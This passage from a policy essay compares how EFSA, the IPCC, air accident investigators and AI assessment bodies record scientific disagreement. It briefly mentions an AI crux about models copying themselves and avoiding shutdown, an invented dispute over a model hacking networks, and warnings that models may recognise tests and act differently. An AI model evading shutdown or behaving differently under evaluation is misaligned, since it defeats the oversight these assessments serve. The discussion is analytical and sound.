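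Nobody decides which body is right. If the other body is an EU agency or scientific committee, EFSA also presents the report to the European Commission, which then has to choose a policy knowing where the two bodies disagree.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) introduced the duty to give reasons. It replaced the old Article 30 on the grounds that divergent opinions had created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. The final law sets no deadline, although a proposed amendment recorded in Parltrack's *1 Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)* would have given the two bodies six months.

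The new law also provides something close to an adjudicator for one narrow type of question. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a chemical meets the legal criteria for a hazard, such as causing cancer, the Commission may ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose an official classification. This procedure doesn't cover questions about how much of the chemical people can safely consume. In serious controversies, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies to verify the evidence.

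### A thousandfold gap over bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and food can linings, and traces of it get into food. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set its tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without harm, at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set it at 200 nanograms. EFSA's previous limit, a temporary one from 2015, was 4,000 nanograms.

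Toxicologists usually get from an animal experiment to such a limit in three steps. They find a dose D at which a harmful effect begins, multiply it by a factor h to get the equivalent dose in humans, and divide by a safety factor u:

limit = D × h / u.

The best account of the gap is the *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026) from the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government. EFSA started from an experiment in which pregnant and nursing mice were given BPA. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. EFSA put D at 530 nanograms, h at 0.0155 and u at 50, which gives 0.16, rounded to 0.2. The 50 is the product of 2.5 for differences between mice and humans, 10 for differences among humans and 2 for other uncertainties.

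BfR started from two experiments in which BPA lowered the sperm count of rats. It let h range from 0.2 to 1.55 and did not fix u at a single value either. It combined the range for h with the other uncertainties and calculated a range of possible limits from each experiment. Then it averaged the lowest values of the two ranges, 140 and 200 nanograms, and rounded up.

| | EFSA | BfR, first rat study | BfR, second rat study |
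|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | More Th17 cells in mice | Lower sperm count | Lower sperm count |
| Starting dose (ng per kg a day) | 530 | 26,000 | 50,000 |
| Total reduction from animal dose to human limit | 3,200-fold | 190-fold | 250-fold |
| Limit before rounding (ng per kg a day) | 0.16 | 140 | 200 |

These figures show where the factor of 1,000 comes from. BfR's starting doses are 49 and 94 times as high as EFSA's because the two bodies chose different effects and studies. EFSA then reduced its dose 13 to 17 times more than BfR did when converting it to a human dose and accounting for uncertainty. The Committee on Toxicity emphasised this later stage, but on its own figures the choice of effect and study mattered more.

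BfR objected to EFSA's choices at each stage. The mice with extra Th17 cells were healthy, and nobody had found the effect in another species. A large American study tested rats for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm. The mice in EFSA's key experiment lived in polycarbonate cages, and polycarbonate is made from BPA, so nobody knows what dose they received. To convert the mouse dose to a human one, EFSA relied on a study that measured BPA in the blood of one or two mice at a time and stopped after an hour. BfR thought that this choice alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

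EFSA's defense was strongest on the choice of effect. The American study did not examine Th17 cells in mice, so it could not refute the finding. Th17 cells play a part in human diseases such as psoriasis and asthma, and a regulator that waits for proof of illness may act too late. Some academic researchers have endorsed EFSA's limit for similar reasons and want regulators to give more weight to university studies that don't follow official test guidelines. The objection to the blood study is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how cautious a regulator ought to be.

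### The joint documents and the ban

EFSA wrote one joint document with BfR and another with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which is interested in BPA because traces can leak into medicines from their packaging. The old Article 30 was still in force, but both documents explain the reasons for the disagreement anyway. According to the Food Packaging Forum, they came out on 19 April 2023, the same day as EFSA's opinion, so readers could see the objections to the new limit immediately.

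The document by EFSA and EMA (2023) narrows the dispute. EMA did not dispute that BPA raised the percentage of Th17 cells in mice. EFSA agreed that nobody had shown a direct causal link between these cells and the type of allergy under discussion. Both were willing, in principle, to base a limit on an early biological sign of harm instead of the illness itself. But EMA wanted direct evidence that the sign leads to the illness, while EFSA would accept a link inferred from the evidence as a whole and add a safety factor for the remaining doubt.

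EMA and EFSA concluded that they could not agree because they used different methods and definitions of harm and served different purposes. EMA decides whether to approve medicines, normally using studies that companies carry out to official standards. EFSA was reassessing a substance already in the food supply and had to use whatever studies existed. The document openly describes these differences but doesn't propose an experiment that could bring the two agencies closer to agreement.

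The European Commission followed EFSA. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), it banned BPA in most materials that touch food from January 2025, with transition periods and a few exceptions. It cited EFSA's limit and explained that no laboratory method could reliably measure the tiny amounts of BPA in food that such a limit would allow.

A rough calculation suggests that BfR's figure would have left the European Commission with more options. The old rules allowed 50 micrograms of BPA to migrate into each kilogram of food, when the tolerable intake was 4,000 nanograms. Reducing that limit in proportion to the tolerable intake gives 0.0025 micrograms under EFSA's new figure and 2.5 under BfR's. The test methods the Commission now requires must generally detect 1 microgram. Inspectors could therefore probably have enforced a limit based on BfR's figure, while EFSA's left little alternative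 to a ban.

The choice between the two limits matters less for whether there was a problem at all. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* estimates that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, and children and adolescents 40 to 870. The upper ends of both ranges exceed even BfR's limit, although the estimates rest on old data.

In June 2026 the Committee on Toxicity adopted BfR's limit. A full assessment of its own would have taken too long, so it compared the reasoning of EFSA and BfR and searched for newer studies. In 2024, after the two European assessments came out, the US Food and Drug Administration had reviewed four studies of BPA's effects on sperm and seen no reason to change its less strict position. The joint documents set out the arguments in a form that a third country could use to reach its own decision, although the regulators still disagreed.

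### Two disputes about glyphosate

Writing down a disagreement sometimes shows that there isn't one. In 2011 a French report on BPA appeared to contradict EFSA, and the Commission asked EFSA to look into it. Eight weeks later, EFSA and the French agency, ANSES, agreed on a joint report (EFSA and ANSES, 2011). According to the trade publication FoodBev, EFSA's experts explained that the French had only identified hazards, while EFSA had assessed the risk.

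The same explanation, which many people give, accounts for only part of the conflict over glyphosate, a very widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

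IARC and the FAO/WHO meeting can both be right, because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the meeting asked whether the residues in food are dangerous. IARC also looked at studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while EFSA judged glyphosate alone because that is what the EU approves. This explains some of the difference between IARC and EFSA.

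But EFSA's conclusion, like IARC's, was about hazard, and the two bodies used different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also had unpublished studies from manufacturers, which outsiders could not check.

They also read some of the same data differently. In one experiment from the 1980s, researchers fed male mice no glyphosate or a low, medium or high dose. They found malignant kidney tumours in 0 of 49, 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 2 of 50 mice. IARC tested whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. The result was statistically significant, since chance would produce a trend at least that strong only 3.7 per cent of the time. EFSA gave more weight to comparing each group with the untreated mice. If two of the 99 mice in the high-dose and untreated groups get tumours by chance, the probability that both are in the high-dose group is

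(50/99) × (49/98) ≈ 0.25,

which is no evidence to speak of.

The trend test is better at detecting an effect that grows with the dose, because it uses all four groups. But there were so few tumours that one fewer mouse with a tumour in the top group would have raised the 3.7 per cent to about 17 per cent. That group also ate about 4,800 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, nearly 10,000 times the intake that EFSA considers acceptable for people.

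Studies of humans have not settled the disagreement. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that worried IARC most. The following year, another team pooled the most heavily exposed groups from several studies and found a 41 per cent higher risk.

IARC and EFSA disagree partly because they answered different questions, and they could settle that part by wording their conclusions more carefully. To settle the rest, they need access to the same studies and have to argue about statistics. EU law has since made access easier. Under the current European Parliament and Council regulation, EFSA publishes the studies behind a company's application, apart from confidential details. Companies must also register each study before they carry it out, and EFSA can reject an application that leaves out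 a registered study without good reason. This makes it harder for a company to run several studies and submit only the favorable ones.

Findings about AI models can conflict in both wording and substance. One institute may report that a model can write working attack code with its safety filters off, while another reports that the public version is unlikely to help criminals. Clearer wording could resolve that conflict, but if the institutes also got different scores on the same hacking test, they have a second disagreement that rewording won't remove.

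### Dissent in air accident reports

A joint report requires two bodies to agree on a text, which is hard if they are on bad terms. Air accident investigators have a rule that works with less cooperation. It is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) administers.

One country leads the investigation of an air crash, normally the one where the crash happened. Others may take part, including those where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed and built. The leading country sends them a draft of the final report and gives them 60 days to comment. It must then either change the report to reflect the substance of their comments or, if the commenting countries wish, append the comments to it. Appended comments should deal only with technical points on which the countries could not agree.

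In October 1999 EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt delegated the investigation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but could not determine why he had made them. Egypt's aviation authority rejected this and argued that a plausible cause was a mechanical fault in the controls of the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down. Neither country persuaded the other, but the NTSB published Egypt's objections with its own report, so readers can compare how each side interpreted the same flight recorders.

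The rule worked less well after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian and American investigators agreed that a false sensor reading had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, but they disagreed about why the sensor had failed. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the failure to an electrical fault. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and it also wanted the report to cover the crew's response in more detail.

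Ethiopia did not append the NTSB's latest comments to its report. According to the NTSB, Ethiopia included a link to an older version. The NTSB then published the full comments on its own website, and France's investigators published theirs too. ICAO has no practical way to force a country to include a dissent, but Ethiopia could not keep the dissent from the public, because the other investigators had been part of the inquiry and knew the evidence.

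The United States and Ethiopia both had interests to protect. A bird strike would mean that Boeing's manufacturing hadn't caused one of the faults, and an emphasis on the crew would shift some attention away from the software. Ethiopia owned the airline and had an interest in the opposite conclusions. These interests are a good reason to have both versions, though they don't show that either was wrong.

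Safety institutes could adopt the rule without a treaty. Any institute that takes part in a joint test could have the right to attach a technical dissent to the report, and to publish it separately if the others leave it out. The dissenting institute would need the complete logs to write one, especially if it had not run the model itself.

### An experiment with forecasters

Appended comments show what each side thinks, but not what would change its mind. Researchers have tried to find that out with *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design a study or a set of questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, organised one on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024.

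It recruited eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed it and questioned each other. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant about 31.

They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

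| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Sceptics | 0.1 per cent | 0.12 per cent |

At the end, the concerned group was still well over 100 times as pessimistic as the sceptics. The small convergence came almost entirely from the group that had spent less time on the project.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

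Such a small effect is less surprising once one works through how a crux operates. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the concerned group gives the METR finding a 40 per cent chance. It would raise its forecast of catastrophe to 26 per cent if the finding came and lower it to 16 per cent if it did not. Its average expected forecast is

0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20 per cent,

which is its forecast today. This has to be so, because anyone who expects to become more optimistic on average should be more optimistic already. The sceptics, however, might give the finding only a 10 per cent chance. They would then expect the concerned group to end up at

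0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 16 = 17 per cent.

The concerned group would likewise expect the sceptics to become more worried. Each group expects the other to change its view, so both may happily agree on a crux that turns out to have little effect.

The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other's arguments, and the groups' short-term expectations did not differ much. They disagreed about what would happen later in the century and about how readily the world changes. Part of their disagreement over 2100 was about timing, since their estimates for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within that period.

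In 2025 the institute checked short-term forecasts from a different project, a tournament it had held in 2022 with 169 participants. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer on this question. Across the tournament, however, people with accurate short-term forecasts did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk, so three years of events had given neither side much reason to concede.

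The institute has since set up a panel of several hundred experts who make regular forecasts about AI. In the first results, published in November 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Regular forecasts track near-term disagreements better than an eight-week debate does, although they won't show who is right about 2100.

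The experiment had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them for their strong disagreements, so its results may not apply to experts in general. The participants also faced an unusually difficult question. Two safety institutes that disagree about whether a model can break into a company's network can resolve their disagreement much more easily, because they can agree on a test this month that would prove one of them wrong.

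### A draft statement for two safety institutes

The table below illustrates a form that no institute uses, and the institutes, model and figures in it are invented. The fields on contested points, uncertainties and reasons follow Article 30, and the right to a separate statement follows Annex 13. The field on what would change each side's view follows the search for cruxes, but here each side makes a commitment about a specific test instead of a forecast about the century.

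| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Findings in dispute | Institute A: Model X can take over a small company's network with little human help. Institute B: it cannot do so reliably. |
| Question each side answered | Both assessed hazard, using the same weight files with safety filters off. Neither estimated how many criminals would use the model. |
| Points both accept | The model can find and exploit common software flaws. Neither institute tested it against active defenders. |
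| Results | On the same 200 tasks, A measured 62 per cent and B 48 per cent. E_n is 1.4, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. |
| Contested choices and their estimated effect | A allowed 5 million tokens per attempt and B allowed 1 million. A thinks this explains 3 of the 14 points, and B thinks it explains 10. |
| Contested inferences | A thinks success in the test carries over to real companies. B thinks that defenders would stop most attacks. |
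| Evidence only one side holds | A withheld two attack methods from the public. B has read them and agrees that A's finding does not depend on them. |
| What would change each view | The institutes will run 50 attempts on a network with active defenders. A will withdraw its finding if fewer than 5 succeed. B will accept A's finding if more than 15 succeed. |
| Next step | Both will run the test under one protocol within 30 days and submit their results before seeing each other's. |
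| Dissent within each institute | One of B's seven reviewers supports A's finding. |
| Separate statements | Each institute may add up to 500 words, which the other may not edit. |
| Expiry | The statement lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the developer releases a new version. |

Institutes would most want to be vague in the field on what would change each view, because an institute that names a threshold risks having to retract a finding in public, and its government may not permit that. The entry above deliberately leaves a gap, so both institutes keep their positions if between 5 and 15 attempts succeed. A result in that range would not show that either was wrong.

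The form would do little to resolve a dispute over honesty, because an institute that suspected the other of inventing its scores would not trust its entries either. The expiry date matters more for AI than for food, because developers soon replace their models, whereas BPA is the same chemical it was in 2023. If one institute refuses to complete a field, the other can publish the statement with that field blank.

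## International scientific assessments

When two institutes complete such a form, other governments can see where they differ, but may also want to know what the rest of the field thinks. In a scientific assessment, a large group of experts reviews the published research on a subject and reports which conclusions it supports and how strongly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done this for climate science since its first report in 1990. Two newer efforts, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations, do the same for AI. None of the three can require a government to accept a finding.

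When results conflict, assessors can work out why or find wording that both sides will accept. The IPCC does both, mostly at different stages.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, and it does no research of its own. The governments first agree on an outline. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), they and observer organisations then nominate experts. The governments elect a committee, called the bureau, which chooses the authors mostly from these nominees, so a government can propose its own experts but cannot appoint them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and include authors from developing countries.

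The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. They may also use reports from governments and companies, but any reviewer who asks must be able to read them. CAISI's and DeepSeek's reports on V4 would qualify under such a rule. The evidence that Anthropic showed only to METR would qualify only if Anthropic let the reviewers see it.

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and governments and experts review the second. For each chapter, two to four review editors who did not write it check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up the reason the authors gave for rejecting a comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments.

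IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. They also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. An author summarising the dispute over V4 might write that the model very likely trailed the best US models (high confidence) and that the lag was three to eight months (low confidence). Readers can see from such a rating that a finding is in dispute but not why, since confidence may be low because the studies disagree or because there are few of them. In experiments in 24 countries, David Budescu and other psychologists found that people took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

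Several rules protect minority views. Authors must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and record valid "views which cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". If significant scientific differences remain after review, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

A separate rule for governments, Principle 10, reprinted in EPA (2016), requires them to try to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". A government can therefore have its dissent recorded by asking, whereas a scientist has to persuade the authors that the view is valid.

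The IPCC also has a procedure for alleged errors, which it adopted in 2011 after withdrawing a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. If the authors deny an error, other scientists examine the passage, and the complaint can go as far as a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the report. This committee cannot impose a correction. If the authors and the officials in charge still cannot agree, the chair may sign a "Contested Erratum", a public notice that the matter must wait until scientists next reassess it. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, so critics cannot use it to reopen a difference of opinion.

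### Approving the summary line by line

Most politicians read only the Summary for Policymakers. Governments *approve* this summary line by line, by consensus, with the scientists in the room. They *accept* the long chapters without discussing each line, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2018). During approval, the scientists can block a sentence that contradicts the chapters, but they cannot easily keep a true sentence that a government wants to remove.

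This happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on ways to limit climate change. Figures in the draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed how fast each group's emissions had grown. The upper-middle-income group, which included China, had grown fastest. Governments were preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and several developing countries feared that the groups would become a basis for new obligations. The governments at the meeting removed the figures, along with much of the text that relied on them.

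The numbers were removed from the summary although nobody had shown that they were wrong, and they stayed in the chapters. The negotiation was therefore about presentation and did not resolve any dispute over the evidence. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut the summary's section on his subject by about three quarters, and he suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers.

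Other authors disagreed about whether the governments had been wrong. David Victor and two colleagues regretted the loss of useful analysis. Navroz Dubash and two others replied that no grouping is neutral. A chart of recent growth in emissions makes middle-income countries look bad, while a chart of total emissions since 1850 makes rich ones look worse. CAISI faced a similar choice when it decided how much weight to give abstract puzzles in its rating of V4. Scientists can explain how each choice affects the result, but they can't determine from the data which one to make.

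The evidence is mixed on whether government approval waters the science down, as critics often say. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final versions and found that recent summaries had usually grown by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval. Summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In the one summary they followed through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the approval meeting, largely to improve clarity and rigour. But a longer summary can still make weaker claims, and some statements have clearly been weakened. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to the words "very high confidence" in a statement that climate change was already affecting natural systems, and the final headline gave no confidence level.

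Some of the caution comes from the scientists. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because researchers did not understand it well enough to agree on a figure. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues later argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". If they are right, the bias would persist even without governments in the process. The omission is a bad precedent for AI, where some of the largest possible harms are also the hardest to estimate.

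The main defense of line-by-line approval is that it commits governments to the text. According to *Governmental approval*, a study of the process, people generally expect approved statements to go unquestioned in the UN climate talks. *Politics of approval* describes sentences and figures from the summaries appearing in ministers' speeches and shaping negotiations, which is also why governments fight over them.

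Approving a scientific summary commits governments only to a limited extent. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. They did not dispute its figures, probably in part because they had approved the summary, but approval did not make them endorse the conclusions other countries drew from the findings.

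### Acid rain and two sets of conclusions

In the early 1980s the United States and Canada tried an assessment with only two governments. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters was falling as acid rain, often on the other side of the border. Canada wanted large American cuts. In August 1980 they agreed to set up joint work groups of officials and scientists to prepare for a treaty.

The work groups finished in 1983. They agreed on much, including that acid deposition had damaged lakes and that pollution crossed the border, but not on how much deposition the environment could tolerate. The Canadian members proposed a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year in rain and snow, which they thought would protect all but the most sensitive lakes and streams. The American members accepted that less pollution would mean less damage but thought the data too weak to support any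 specific limit. The report printed separate Canadian and American conclusions.

Both positions had some scientific basis, since the relation between dose and damage varied from lake to lake. But agreeing on a number would also have made clear roughly how much the United States had to cut, and the Reagan administration opposed new controls. The governments then commissioned separate reviews of the work, Canada from its Royal Society and the United States from a White House panel under the physicist William Nierenberg. The American reviewers also recommended reducing emissions without waiting for complete knowledge. In the same year, the US National Research Council found that, averaged over eastern North America, deposition would fall roughly in proportion to emissions, which weakened the argument that cuts might achieve nothing.

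Agreement took another eight years, and most of what changed in that time was political. Canada committed to halving its emissions in the east, so US officials could no longer say that Canada was asking for more than it would do itself. George H. W. Bush promised action on acid rain in his 1988 campaign. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Emissions trading was expected to make cuts cheaper. Congress passed the controls in 1990, and in March 1991 the two countries signed an Air Quality Agreement that largely wrote their domestic commitments into a treaty.

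Science played a smaller part in this. The US government spent about half a billion dollars on a ten-year research programme, but the final assessment came too late to shape the law. It also found less damage than many people had feared: about 4 per cent of the lakes in the surveyed regions were acidic. The United States therefore accepted controls just as the evidence of damage was becoming somewhat less alarming, and it never had to accept Canada's 20-kilogram target.

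The separate conclusions were still useful because they distinguished the disputed number from the many points that both sides accepted, as the joint documents on bisphenol A did later. However, they could not make anyone willing to act.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

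The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for that edition, which gave governments much less power than they have in the IPCC. Governments nominated an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. Bengio appointed the writers and had final say over everything, including the wording. If the advisers could not agree, he would decide, and any who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments therefore cannot delete an embarrassing figure, but they have not committed themselves to the text either.

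Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limited the advisers' role to technical feedback. Their account of the process does not mention dissenting footnotes. They address disagreement in the text instead, describing the views experts hold but not how many experts hold each one. For example, they report that some economists expect new work to replace the jobs AI takes over, while others expect large losses of employment and pay. They also present four scenarios for AI's progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

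The contributors are diverse, but representation is uneven. One of the writers works at Concordia AI, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing are senior advisers. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. Staff of Britain's AISI help run the secretariat, although AISI produces some of the findings the writers assess. The chair's control of the text limits this conflict of interest, but a Chinese company in dispute with AISI might still reasonably ask for a different secretariat.

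The first edition of the International AI Safety Report had the backing of 30 countries, including the United States and China. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), an interim report from November 2025, listed advisers from 30 countries. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists advisers from 29, including China but not the United States. The US government commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to endorse it. Nobody has established whether the government objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international projects, as it was doing elsewhere at the time.

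### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote that August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

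The appointments were more contentious. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only publish reports and has no authority over AI. Ukraine had a narrower concern about a conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel has two American and two Chinese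 members.

The resolution contains no rule on dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes and, by a two-thirds majority, change the wording of the annual report. Governments adopted neither idea. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, carries a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that they were not unanimous, but the report does not show who objected to what.

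| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau, mostly from nominations | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| What governments do to the text | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Comment through advisers | Nothing formal |
| Who has the last word | Governments by consensus on the summary, authors on the chapters | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
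| How dissent appears | In the text, an annex or the record of the meeting | In the text; the first edition's rules also allowed footnotes or an appendix | No rule in the resolution |
| Time between full reports | Five to nine years | About a year | One year planned |

The report warns that AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share, and that models may recognise a test and behave differently. These points support several of METR's worries about Anthropic, but they do not independently confirm the findings of Bengio's other report, the AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, two more of the panel's members are senior advisers to the AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A statement that appears in both reports should therefore carry somewhat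 more weight than if it appeared in only one, but much less than if the two were independent.

### Can they examine two conflicting evaluations?

Neither body's mandate prevents it from comparing two national findings. The UN panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and it can set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. A working group could therefore calculate E_n from CAISI's and DeepSeek's published scores for V4, explain the different token budgets and state how much of the gap remained. Bengio's team could do the same in one of its updates.

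Neither body has a laboratory or the power to demand the logs for each task, obtain a closed model or order a new test. If the published papers don't explain why findings conflict, the assessors can only report that they do. The panel has shown no sign of taking on disputes between evaluators, and its planned briefs cover subjects such as child safety and the environment. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which is the subject of some of the disputes that governments care about most.

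Climate scientists had a similar disagreement, which the IPCC documented but a separate laboratory resolved by checking the data. In the 1990s, surface thermometers showed clear warming, while a satellite record compiled at the University of Alabama in Huntsville showed very little in the lower atmosphere. The IPCC described the discrepancy in 2001 but could not fully explain it. In 2005, Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, who ran a rival satellite record, found that the Alabama team had applied a correction for satellite drift with the wrong sign. The Alabama team accepted the finding, and correcting the error raised its warming trend by about 40 per cent. In 2007, the IPCC reported that the records were largely consistent.

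The IPCC also has joint tests to assess. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, dozens of climate-modelling groups, including Chinese and American ones, run the same experiments and share the output, some of it in time for each IPCC report. The AI bodies would have more evidence to assess if AI evaluators did the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun running joint exercises on a small scale, without China.

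### What makes governments listen

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a collection of case studies, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson gave the best-known account of what makes an assessment influential. They argued that an assessment influences people only if they see it as relevant to their decisions, credible as science, and legitimate, meaning that its authors treated their interests and views fairly. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so an assessment that Canadians find credible and fair may strike Americans as neither.

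In the 1980s, researchers studying acid rain in Europe built a computer model called RAINS, which calculated where each country's sulphur came down. They worked at an institute near Vienna that had members from both sides of the Cold War. National teams used a shared manual to map how much acid their own soils and lakes could tolerate. Governments then used the model and the maps to negotiate a treaty in 1994, working from thresholds that their own scientists had estimated. The United States and Canada never had such thresholds.

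The American acid rain programme fits too, since its research was respectable but came too late to be relevant. The work groups of 1983 fit less well. The Reagan administration refused to make cuts even though its own reviewers found the case for them credible. The country adopted cuts seven years later, but not because a new assessment had persuaded it. The three qualities may be necessary for an assessment to persuade a government, but they are not sufficient, and a government can act for other reasons without them.

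It is hard to test whether an assessment needs credibility and legitimacy to have influence, because researchers usually ask about these qualities after they know whether the assessment had any influence. By then, officials have a reason to call a report credible if they acted on it and biased if they ignored it. A proper test would record what governments think of an assessment before they decide what to do about it.

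The two AI bodies provide some early evidence. At the UN, the United States' stated objections were about legitimacy, as the theory would predict. But the United States stopped supporting the AI Safety Report between two editions that had the same chair and gave advisers a similar role. The main change was a new US administration, which took office nine days before the first edition appeared, so better procedures might not have preserved US support.

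The UN panel has difficulty being relevant to its whole audience because different groups want different things. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel seems to have listened to the governments, since half of its eight headline findings are about who has AI and who can use it. Those findings are useful to most UN members but of little help to a government deciding whether to believe CAISI about Kimi K3.

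Credibility depends partly on independence. Governments tried to protect the panel by limiting the UN bureaucracy to administrative and logistical support, as CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had still not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Its members come from companies and governments as well as universities, according to Minkara, so the question is fair. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel's report is a little less strict, calling a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option".

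### Assessments and release dates

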